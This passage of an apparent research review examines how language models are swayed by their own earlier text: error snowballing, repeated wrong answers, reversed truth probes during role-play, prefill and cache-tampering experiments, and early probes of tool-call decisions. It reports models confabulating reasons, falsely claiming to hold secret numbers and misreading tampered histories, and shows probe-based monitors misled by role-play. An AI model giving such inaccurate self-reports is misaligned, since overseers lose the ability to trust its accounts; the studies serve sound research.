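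The gap between p and q may not be an effect of the false claim, although the analysis above assumes it is. Suppose that each claim has a 20% chance of being false in half of all answers and a 50% chance in the other half, where the topics are harder. Even if no claim affects another, a false claim will follow a false one 41% of the time and a true one 32% of the time. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by leaving out answers whose claims were all supported or all unsupported, but the remaining topics still differ in difficulty. Measuring the effect of the false claim would require replacing it with a true one and letting the model continue from the same point.

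## The model's own mistakes and reversed facts in long histories

Earlier turns of a conversation stay in a model's input, along with any mistakes in them. Self-conditioning means that a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. It resembles snowballing within one answer but is easier to study, because researchers can rewrite the earlier turns and leave the current question unchanged.

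### A running sum over 100 turns

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured self-conditioning with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the user names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the result. The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

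All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. If a model had the same accuracy p on every turn, its chance of a perfect record would fall to one half after

t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

turns, which is about 69 turns for an accuracy of 99%. The best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below one half within 15 turns. Accuracy on single turns also declined as the task went on, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to a total that was already wrong.

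A longer history might cause this decline whatever it contains. To separate the effect of length from the effect of mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and chose what share of them were wrong. When none were wrong, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length matters. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. (The paper presents the accuracy for each error rate only as a graph.)

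Larger models handled long histories better, but not mistakes in those histories. Given an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100, but they still got worse as the error rate rose. The scoring may exaggerate this effect somewhat, because a model that returned to the true total after a mistake would change the total by the wrong amount and be marked wrong.

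Thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, did not show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking versions at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training favours correct answers over likely continuations. They also found that the models never referred back to their earlier answers in their reasoning, so the models may have avoided the mistakes rather than resisted their influence. Written reasoning alone did not prevent the effect, since ordinary models that reasoned step by step still got worse as the error rate rose.

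The dictionary and all the words remained in the prompt throughout, so the model still had everything it needed. It had not written the artificial answers itself, so seeing mistakes in the assistant's turns was enough to lower its accuracy.

### Drafts that the model has judged wrong

A model can also state a correct assessment and then fail to act on it. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of this in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 reasoning models problems with one or two incorrect draft solutions each, and told the models to check each draft, give a verdict and then write a correct solution. The eight sets of problems covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and a number puzzle. The researchers kept only problems that strong open models solved some of the time.

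Most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on the mathematics problems after seeing one wrong draft. On 21 problems from the 2025 HMMT mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 58.6% to 20.5% and Qwen3-32B from 49.7% to 36.9%. The stronger proprietary models lost less. GPT-5 fell from 91.1% to 84.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99.4%.

Cheng and colleagues then looked only at the answers in which the model had correctly labelled the draft as wrong. The table compares percent accuracy without a draft to percent accuracy after such a verdict. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and in the Game of 24 the model must make 24 from four numbers.

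| Model | HMMT 2025 | GPQA | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 57.2 → 33.9 | 44.8 → 25.0 | 78.5 → 79.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.5 → 64.3 | 57.9 → 48.9 | 77.5 → 80.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 → 46.3 | 44.5 → 32.3 | 76.2 → 74.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.3 → 51.4 | 55.3 → 43.3 | 78.3 → 70.3 |
| Nemotron-7B | 63.1 → 72.1 | 50.8 → 56.5 | 75.6 → 76.8 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 → 85.7 | 66.5 → 66.0 | 79.4 → 76.0 |

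Nemotron-7B scored higher on all three tasks after rejecting a draft than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B scored about 20 points lower on two of them. Counting only the attempts in which the check succeeded should raise the models' scores, so the remaining losses are striking.

But the check itself seems to hurt GPT-OSS-20B. Given a wrong draft on HMMT 2025, it scored 20.5% when told to check the draft and 42.3% without that instruction. On AIME 2025, another competition, its score was 18.8% with the instruction and 46.6% without it, not far below the 51.9% it reached with no draft. On GPQA, a loss of 20 points remained even without the instruction. Having the models first check a draft for an unrelated problem would measure how much of the loss comes from checking.

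The Game of 24 gives better evidence that the draft's content matters. A solution to this puzzle is a tree of arithmetic operations, so the researchers could count the edits needed to turn one solution into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without it. This was generally true even when the model had judged the draft wrong, and removing the prompt's invitation to reuse sound ideas made little difference. The table's last column shows that the resemblance did not always cause errors.

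A verdict on the whole draft may not identify which step to avoid, so the model could reject the final answer and still reuse the step that led to it. Telling models that the draft was wrong had similarly mixed results. With this warning, GPT-OSS-20B scored 27.1% on HMMT 2025, while Nemotron-32B scored 77.1%, close to its 80.4% without a draft.

Training can strengthen the connection between a model's verdict on a draft and the solution it writes next. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on examples in which it rejected a draft and then solved the problem from scratch. Its accuracy after rejecting a draft rose from 33.9% to 45.3% on HMMT 2025 but fell from 43.3% to 38.7% on AIME 2025. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts. These results fit the idea that an assessment can be present without controlling the output, but the researchers did not probe the hidden states to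 check whether the assessment was still readable while the model wrote its new solution.

The main results also mix a model's own text with other models' text. The drafts appeared in the user's message and came from the three strongest open models on each task. Nemotron-32B was always one of the three, so some of the drafts it received could be its own, while GPT-OSS-20B was never among them and received only other models' drafts. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own previous attempt, and its accuracy gradually declined. Taking a majority vote over independent attempts improved accuracy.

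### How often models repeat an earlier answer

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found that most of a model's new errors repeat the wrong answer already in its history, which suggests that earlier errors do more than distract it. They tested seven open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on GPQA. In one condition, the history showed the user asking the same question several times and the assistant giving the same wrong answer each time. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer once. The researchers picked the wrong answer at random from the options, so it was not necessarily one the model would have chosen.

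GPQA has four options per question, so if a model spread its errors evenly, a third of them would match the answer in the history. The actual share was between 45% and 87% after two wrong turns, depending on the model, and between 75% and 99% after ten. The answers also became less varied. Nam and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 50 questions and measured the entropy of the chosen options, rather than of next-token probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 2 bits. The table shows four of the seven models.

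| Model | Errors repeating the history: 2 turns | 10 turns | User's suggestion | Entropy: no history | 2 turns | 10 turns | User's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 99% | 56% | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 90% | 61% | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 77% | 74% | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87% | 94% | 47% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.31 |

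Entropy also fell when the answer in the history was correct, so the drop reflects agreement with the history rather than error. The simplest explanation is that the model imitates its earlier replies. Ten identical replies to the same question serve as ten demonstrations of how the assistant responds, and a model can copy them without any change in what it could work out for itself. Nam and colleagues found only a weak correlation between accuracy on a question before and after the wrong turns, so after those turns models got some questions wrong that they could answer reliably in a fresh conversation.

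The study also allows a rough comparison between the effects of the assistant's text and the user's. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took a position on 56 controversial claims. Without any history, they departed from their usual position less than 5% of the time. This rose to 28% when the opposite view appeared as the assistant's earlier reply, and to 18% when the user supported it. On coding problems, the user's text reduced accuracy more, by an average of 45%, compared with 36% after five wrong replies from the assistant. On spatial reasoning, the effects were about equal. The conditions differ in wording and often in the number of repetitions, so these figures do not isolate the effect of who appears to have written the text.

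### Errors in the history and errors in the environment

In the running-sum task, researchers can remove a mistake completely by correcting the transcript. An agent, a model that acts through software tools, may also have changed a file or a database, and correcting the transcript does not undo that change. Sinha and colleagues judged that between 20% and 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks resembled self-conditioning. In such failures, however, both the record of a mistake and the mistake's consequences are usually present.

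Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, separated the two. In their first experiment, an agent used tools to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan. The researchers paused 319 runs after the agent entered a wrong value. They edited the history but left the wrong value in the grid, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The score is the share of the next two or three unresolved entries that were correct at the end.

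| History given to the model | Entries correct |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Neutral note added | 50.6% |
| Note added that identifies the error and gives the correct value | 65.8% |
| Wrong entry rewritten as the correct one | 43.7% |

A history that hid the error led to worse results than one that showed it, even though the rewritten entry contained the correct value. The model may have treated that entry as finished, but this would explain less than half of the loss, because 4.1 of the 6.4 points came from other entries.

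The second experiment also varied the environment. After an agent changed a database, the researchers independently chose whether the change was actually in the database and whether the confirmation in the history reported success or failure. The table shows how often the two models then completed the whole task.

| | Change missing from database | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| History reports success | 28.5% | 48.9% |
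| History reports failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

The models did best when the history was accurate. A report of success lowered the completion rate by 17 points when the change was missing and raised it by 10 when the change was present. Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more models, and the difference between these two effects was statistically clear in six of the eight models tested in total.

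An agent's record of a mistake can therefore be useful evidence about its surroundings, not just a bad example to imitate. The size of the effects is harder to interpret. In the grid experiment, the truthful note appeared as a message from the user, while the false entry appeared as the agent's own action. In the database experiment, the failure message also stated that no data had changed, so it gave more information than a report of failure alone. Other models wrote most of the histories, so it is unclear whether a model treats its own record differently.

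### Facts that change sides during a conversation

The experiments so far measured what models wrote. The reversal that Lampinen and colleagues found in Gemma 3 27B took place in the hidden states. To measure it, they followed each yes-or-no question with both possible answers and read the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". On basic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, they trained a linear probe to recognise the correct answer. They then summed the difference in probe scores over all questions:

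margin = ∑ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, incorrect answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability. A positive margin means correct answers lie on the "factual" side, and a negative margin means the sides have switched.

Their first test was a short conversation in which the user declares "opposite day" and the assistant gives two false answers. The margin for basic science questions became negative, and a probe for ethical answers also reversed. These probes might have been detecting which answer the model was expected to give. The researchers therefore included opposite-day examples in the training data for the other tests, so that the probe's direction had to mark the correct answer with or without the instruction.

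This stricter probe still reversed in several longer conversations:

| Conversation | Source of the text | Margin on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| The model discusses its consciousness | Published conversation with another model | Reversed |
| The same discussion | Nearly the same user messages, with Gemma's own replies | Reversed |
| The model describes chakras and calls itself a god | Script by a language model | Reversed |
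| Two models argue about whether they are conscious | Script by a language model | Switched back and forth with the role |
| The assistant tells a story about a civilisation inside the sun | Script by a language model | Hardly changed |
| The assistant tells a story about a model becoming conscious | Script by a language model | Changed slightly |

Gemma's answers changed too. Its accuracy on chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0% after the chakra conversation, and on consciousness questions from 86.4% to 36.4% after the consciousness conversation. Accuracy on basic science fell only from 99% to 95% in either case. Questions about what kind of system the model is were less stable, with accuracy falling from 90% to 63.3% after the chakra conversation. (For consciousness, "correct" means denying that the model has subjective experience, which is open to dispute. The group chose chakras as a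 less ambiguous case.)

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance level even without a conversation, so the group could not test it further. The problem also affected Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that looks for a truth direction without labelled answers. Its directions often did worse than chance on the conversation's topic, and sometimes on basic facts too.

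Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering, which means pushing the hidden state along a chosen direction. They used a direction that predicted "Yes" on basic questions, taken at the token before the answer. With no prior conversation, the push made "Yes" more likely on both topics. After the chakra conversation, the same push had the opposite effect and made "No" more likely, but after the consciousness conversation it still favoured "Yes". The experiment does not show that the factuality direction controls the answer, because the researchers found that direction at a different position, after the answer was already in the input.

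It is also unclear how much of the reversal comes from the assistant's replies. The replayed and live versions of the consciousness conversation had different replies but almost the same user messages, so the user messages might account for much of the change. The stories show that text in the assistant's turn is not enough by itself to cause a reversal. To separate the two influences, an experiment could keep the user's messages and replace the assistant's replies with ones that decline the role.

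### Role-play as an explanation

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, and do not think the model has changed its beliefs. On this view, the direction represents what is true from the current speaker's standpoint, so a reversed margin correctly reflects the conversation.

The argument between two models supports this view, since the margin followed whichever side the model was on. A test that added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation also supports it. The user said the conversation was an evaluation and asked for a critique, and the assistant listed problems with its earlier replies. The margin then moved much of the way back, though it did not become positive. Such a quick recovery is hard to reconcile with permanent loss, although the critique itself indicated which claims were wrong.

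The opposite-day training excludes a direction that simply follows an instruction to give false answers, but it does not rule out role-play, in which the model plays a character who believes false claims. Even if role-play explains the reversal, the reversal can still do harm. A user who sincerely asks about chakras may get the character's answer, and a fixed probe would score that answer as factual.

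A reversed margin shows that the hidden state still separates correct answers from incorrect ones, but the state may not represent which answers are correct in the real world. The character is wrong about almost everything on the topic, so a probe that detects agreement with the character would produce the same reversal. To distinguish real-world correctness from agreement with the character, researchers could give the character a mixture of true and false beliefs on one topic and train a new probe within those conversations. If the probe could separate the character's true beliefs from its false ones on new questions, the model's original assessment would still be readable while it played the role.

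## Whether the model keeps its original intention

The idea that a model's own output overwrites its earlier assessment assumes that the model tends to continue in line with the text already in its answer (self-consistency pressure), and that it had formed an intention or an assessment before it wrote anything. Good evidence supports the first assumption. The evidence for a stored intention is harder to interpret, because an experiment that changes the intention usually changes the request too.

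### Sticking with a visible answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it change its answer. In the second round, the model saw either its first answer or "xx". It also saw advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first one was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, it never changed its answer.

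Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city. Copying does not explain this, because when the researchers replaced the model's visible answer with the wrong one on an easy task it always got right, the model changed it 74.5% of the time. When they attributed the visible answer to another model, seeing it no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. Gemma then changed its answer in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% without it.

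The pressure to keep a visible answer can be overcome. Contradictory advice changed 39.2% of visible answers, and it lowered the model's confidence about twice as much as the advice's stated accuracy justified.

The pressure also doesn't require the model to have intended the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) placed each of the four options of a multiple-choice question in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked six open models how likely the option was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for options in the assistant's turn, depending on how the question was asked. Only one of the four options can be a model's top choice, yet the four confidences added up to between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn, compared with 135% to 243% in the user's. Some of the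 gap may come from wording, since some prompts asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

A label has a much smaller effect when a model grades text. Satla and Nagaraj (2026) found in *Labels, Sources and Routes* that 40 model versions scored the same text an average of 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to the model itself.

### Entropy on self-written text

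A model's own text also changes its next-token probabilities. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, report that entropy is three to four times lower when a tuned model reads its own output than when it reads other text. Part of that gap comes from comparing different kinds of text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages. (A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural.)

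A fairer test used answers from five tuned models to the same 20 questions. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of any other model. For Llama, the entropy was lower still when the answers were in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama, before post-training, did not have lower entropy on the tuned version's answers than on the other models' answers, so the tuned version's answers are not simply easier for any model to predict.

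However, the base Llama was reading the tuned model's text, not its own. A test on OLMo-3 32B is more informative because the model at each stage of training read its own text. The base model showed almost no effect. After training on example answers, entropy was lower on self-written text, but only in the assistant's turn. Training on pairs of better and worse answers extended the effect to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning strengthened it.

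The effect also grew with model size. Models with about 2 billion parameters showed almost none, while those with about 70 billion had entropy 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own text. A reduction of 0.1 nats is like removing about 10% of equally likely options for the next token, and a reduction of 0.4 nats is like removing about a third. Each size class had only two or three models, so differences between model families may explain some of the trend.

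Asvin G. and Lindsey call this implicit self-recognition. But the model's own answers consist mostly of words to which it assigned high probability, and reading such words might be enough to make it more confident, even if it doesn't represent who wrote them.

### How surprise changes the next prediction

To test this, Asvin G. and Lindsey held the text fixed, appended one token and measured how the entropy changed. They repeated this with tokens from 20 ranks of the model's probabilities, from the most likely to quite unlikely ones. The results roughly followed a straight line:

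ΔH/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

H is the entropy before the new token, ΔH is the change in entropy after it, and S is the token's surprise, −log p. A low-probability token has a high S and tends to raise the entropy. When the software samples tokens from the model's own probabilities, S equals H on average, so the first term averages zero and β is the average relative change.

The slope a was similar in all conditions. The intercept β was close to zero on web text for both the base and the tuned Llama, but strongly negative for the tuned model in the chat format. As an invented example, suppose a = 0.3, β = −0.2 and the entropy H is 1 nat. A token with a probability of 60% has a surprise of 0.51 and lowers the entropy to 0.65, while one with a probability of 5% has a surprise of 3.0 and raises it to 1.4.

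The chat measurements came from the end of the prompt, so they describe the effect of an answer's first token. That token often determines the form of the answer, so it may be unusually informative. A steady loss of 20% per token would leave about 1% of the original entropy after 20 tokens, so β is unlikely to remain that negative throughout a long answer.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also found directions in the hidden states that track surprise. Pushing the states towards those typical of unsurprising tokens lowered the output entropy, and pushing them the other way raised it. Directions that track entropy were just as easy to find, but pushing along them in chat changed the output entropy by only 0.04 nats. The surprise directions therefore help to control the model's confidence, while the entropy directions have little effect on it.

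A model can thus become more confident without changing its assessment of the question, much as its entropy drops soon after it begins a fabrication. The same reaction does not explain well what Kumaran and colleagues observed. Their model's answer was a single letter, and later attributing it to another model removed the effect, even though the attribution did not change how expected the letter was.

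### A topic settled before the first word

Tuned models are also confident about which topic they will write about. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama eight open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each. For every request, the tuned model named fewer different topics than the base model, and its most common topic made up a larger share of its answers. They conclude that the tuned model commits to a topic before its first token.

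They then tested what happens when an answer starts on another topic. They took the opening of the model's answer to a specific request, such as "Haggis is" from "Describe haggis", and used it as a prefill after either that request or the open one. Over the next few hundred tokens, the tuned model's entropy was higher after the open request in all eight domains. (In one sentence, the paper gives the opposite result, but its abstract and figure both match the result given here.) The base model's entropy was higher after the specific request.

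A conflict with a planned topic would produce this result, but so might other differences between the requests. "Describe haggis" gives the model more information about the coming answer than "Think of a food" does, which could lower entropy without any plan. The base model's reversal counts against this explanation but is itself unexplained. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that the prefill narrows an otherwise open answer, but the prefill was the same after both requests.

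A better control would use the model's favourite food as well as haggis. If the model usually picks pizza, researchers could begin its answers to "Describe pizza" and "Think of a food" with "Pizza is", then measure how much higher the entropy is for the second request. A larger increase for haggis would point to a conflict with the favoured topic, because both comparisons change the request in the same way.

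### When no earlier choice can have existed

A favourite topic differs from a choice made on one particular occasion. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains the difference with a secret number. Suppose a user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10, keep it secret and reply only "DONE". Every run then contains the same tokens, and therefore the same hidden states and cache, apart from tiny rounding differences. The user then asks for the number, and the model answers 7 in one run and 3 in another. The runs first diverged when the software sampled that answer, so the earlier state cannot have held a 7 in one run and a 3 in the other.

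Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) had made a similar point about the game of 20 questions in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, regenerating the model's reply can produce a different object that also fits all the previous answers.

Shkolnikov tested the argument on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B with lists of ten options and found that the models kept a secret choice only if it was somewhere in the text. Their later answers were spread over the ten options when the prompt only told them to choose secretly, but they gave the secret choice about 99.9% of the probability when the prompt stated it. They also followed a randomly drawn choice about 99% of the time once it was in the history.

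Consumer products have the same limitation. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) played five guessing games with ChatGPT's voice mode, which claimed each time to have picked a five-digit number. It contradicted its own hints in all five games, and once rejected the only number that still fitted them. In a game of Hangman reproduced in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), GPT-5.1 said when asked that it had never stored a word. A system can avoid the problem by writing the secret in hidden reasoning and keeping that reasoning between turns, because the secret is then part of the model's input.

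The argument rules out a choice made in advance only when the choice differs between runs with identical text. A preference that the prompt produces every time can exist before the model answers. Satla and Nagaraj asked 43 model versions for a random integer from 1 to 10, and 38 of them returned 7 most often. The "commitment" to a topic must be a preference of this kind. If a model names pizza in 30 of 50 runs and sushi in the other 20, the sushi runs are not departures from a plan to write about pizza.

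The harmfulness of a request is also the same in every run, so the argument doesn't rule out that a model can assess it before it writes the first word. The correctness of a randomly sampled answer, however, can vary between runs.

### Swapping the cached request

The most direct test for a stored intention comes from an experiment in which Asvin G. and Lindsey edited the cache. They told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the beginning of its answer. The model had to answer the user, look for signs of a prefill and end with a verdict. The experiment to produce a false report went as follows:

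1. The user writes "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The model freely chooses a food and writes about it. Left alone, it would correctly report no prefill.
2. In a separate run, the model processes "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting", a request of the same length in tokens. The software saves the keys and values for that message.
3. The software overwrites the cached entries for the original user message with the saved ones. It leaves the entries for the answer alone.
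4. The model continues from the edited cache, examines its answer and gives its verdict.

The swap made the model report a prefill when there had been none. It did so in all eight domains for at least one starting point, and in five when it began at the first token of the answer. Counting any successful starting point makes the result look somewhat stronger, because it allows several attempts per domain.

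The experiment also worked in reverse. When the answer to "Think of a food" began with a prefill about haggis, the model usually detected it. Swapping in the entries for "Describe haggis" suppressed the model's report of the prefill. In the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered a report, the probability of a report was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. After the swap, it was 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four domains.

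The swap still worked when it was made after the model had finished its answer, just before the model examined it. The model must therefore have used the cached entries for the user's message then, which is good evidence that the cached prompt remains in use. The verdict did not depend on the surprise signal. When Asvin G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the swap's change that lay along the surprise and entropy directions, the verdict stayed the same. Applying the rest of the change reproduced the swap's whole effect on the verdict.

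They interpret the result as a comparison between the answer and an intention stored at the user's message. But the swap replaces the request along with any intention:

| Answer | Request before the swap | Verdict | Request after the swap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own choice of food | Think of a food | Not prefilled | Describe haggis | Prefilled |
| Begins with a prefill about haggis | Think of a food | Prefilled | Describe haggis | Not prefilled |

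After the swap in the first row, the model has in effect received a request for haggis, but the answer is about something else. A reader could suspect tampering from that exchange without knowing what the writer had planned. In the second row, the swap turns an odd opening into the obvious one. Comparing the answer with the request would explain both changes.

This does not fully explain why the model reported the haggis prefill before the swap, since haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food". The model may have detected that haggis was not the food it would have picked. It may also have responded to the wording. In a published example without a prefill, the model's answer to a similar request included the phrase "The concept I've chosen to explain", whereas "Haggis is" does not mention a choice.

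Swapping between two equally open requests would be more informative. Suppose the model usually picks pizza for "Think of a food" and sushi for "Name a food". Both answers suit both requests, so after a swap the answer would conflict only with the food the model favours. If the model then reported that its answer was prefilled, it would have to be using its preference. Researchers could swap the entries in only the deeper layers, leaving the early layers, which stay closer to the words, to find out whether the model had stored that preference or worked it out again from the words.

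### Changing the state but not the words

An earlier experiment comes closer to changing only the intention. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and prefilled its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model typically called it an accident.

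Lindsey next added a vector for the concept of bread to the hidden states at the original sentence, before the prefill. The model then accepted "bread" as intended more often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Adding a vector for a random other word did not have this effect, nor did adding the bread vector after the prefill, at the user's question about whether the word was an accident. The model could still copy out the sentence, so the intervention had not simply replaced the text it was reading.

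This is stronger evidence than the cache swap that something beyond the literal request affects the verdict. But as Lindsey points out, the model might either consult a stored prediction of its next word or work out afresh what it would have said. If the states at the sentence now contain "bread", working it out afresh would also produce "bread". The effect was strongest slightly past the middle layers, which suggests that the model uses something more abstract than the words but does not establish that it stored a plan.

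### Noticing a prefill and resisting it

A model may continue a passage even if it can tell that the passage departs from what it would have written. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026; not the group behind ForeSight) measured separately whether models notice such passages and whether they continue them. They used questions about everyday preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn.

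Asked afterwards whether the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions and never disowned text that was really its own. The rate for tampered reasoning rose to 95% with the most effective of the prompts they tried. Noticing an insertion and returning to the original preference often came apart:

| Place of the insertion | Noticed it but went along | Resisted without reporting it |
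|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |

Noticing inserted reasoning and resisting it seemed to depend on different cues. When the researchers had another model rephrase the inserted text, Claude models noticed it much more often but resisted it about as much as they had without the rephrasing. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's preference.

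Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position in 48.6% of the cases with tampered reasoning, so the model does not always follow the text in its own turn. But the question was still in the context, and Wang and colleagues had chosen questions that the model answered consistently. The model could therefore have reached its usual preference again without having kept it. They studied only behaviour and did not look for the preference in the hidden states.

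Some apparent awareness came from incidental features of the transcripts. In one set, the software had inserted hidden formatting tags into the messages, and removing them substantially changed how often models denied writing the text. Some models were also more likely to say they had written successful code than failed attempts. When the researchers only asked models to continue a tampered conversation, the models almost never mentioned the tampering, including some that could detect it when asked.

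## Early decisions in reasoning models

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens of chain of thought before its answer, which gives its output the most room to overwrite an earlier assessment. Several groups have found that a probe can predict the eventual answer or action before the reasoning starts. This is relevant to overwriting only if the probe detects a decision the model has already made, and the prediction can succeed for other reasons.

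### Predicting the answer from the prompt

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural-network probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt. The probes predicted six features of the coming answer, including its length, the animal that would appear in a story and the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. They did better than guessing on all six and also worked, though less well, on datasets not used in training.

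Dong and colleagues applied the probes for two of the features at evenly spaced points in the answer. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model starts with an overall plan, then concentrates on local word choice, and that the plan becomes clearer again as the text accumulates. But they reused their existing probes instead of refitting them at each point, so accuracy may have fallen in the middle because the same information lay along a different direction there. In the story task, the last readings also came just before the animal's name.

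In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) used linear probes at the last prompt token of Llama-3.1-8B to predict the answer the model would give after an explanation. If the probe was confident enough, they used its prediction and skipped the explanation. Across 27 text classification datasets, this reduced computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Probes also predicted refusals. On a mixture of malicious and benign requests, the probes made a confident prediction in 83% of cases and were right in over 90% of those.

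Many of these tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, may not need an explanation. The early signal can also be rough. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), predictions from early in the reasoning were less accurate than the answers models gave with no reasoning. The paper concludes that this signal is a vague impression of the answer rather than the result of a precise plan.

### Tool use before the first thought

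In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a model's decision whether to call a software tool. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, in which an available tool suits some requests but not others. They trained a separate linear probe at each of nine positions, from the end of the prompt to the first token after the reasoning.

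Before any reasoning, the AUC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. It dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. An outdated direction can't explain the dip, because the group refitted the probe at each position. They attribute it to uncertainty introduced by the thinking. The wording may also matter. The prompt and the reasoning end in much the same way in every example, but 5% of the way in, one model run may be quoting the request while another lists the tools. (A fixed role marker had a similar advantage over mid-sentence tokens when probes looked for harmful text.)

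The probes' predictions before and after the reasoning agreed in over 80% of cases, so the early tendency usually persisted. But that tendency comes from the prompt, and it doesn't show that the model had already decided whether to call a tool. If half of all prompts led to a tool call in 90% of runs and the other half in 10%, a probe that only distinguished the two kinds of prompt would have an AUC of 0.90, even if the model made every decision during the reasoning.

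The probe may also be picking up the prompt's content. Some When2Call examples offer no tools, so a probe that detects an empty tool list can predict "no call" without detecting any decision. A classifier given only the words of the request and the tool list would help show how much of the signal comes from such clues.

### Steering and rationalisation

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether the signal influences the action. They computed the average difference between end-of-prompt states that led to a tool call and those that did not, then added it to the model's hidden states to induce a call or subtracted it to suppress one. They report that this flipped the action in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows the results for the strongest intervention, with 100 examples for each value.

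| Model | Benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Pushing along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no actions, so the effect depends on the direction. However, the group pushed the hidden states throughout the prompt and the reasoning, so the experiment does not show that the state before the reasoning determines the action. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned. With its thinking mode off, the same push on When2Call suppressed only 18% of calls and induced only 29%. If the model had decided before it began to reason, reasoning should make little difference to how easily it is steered. Reasoning may make steering easier because a longer text gives the push more tokens to act on.

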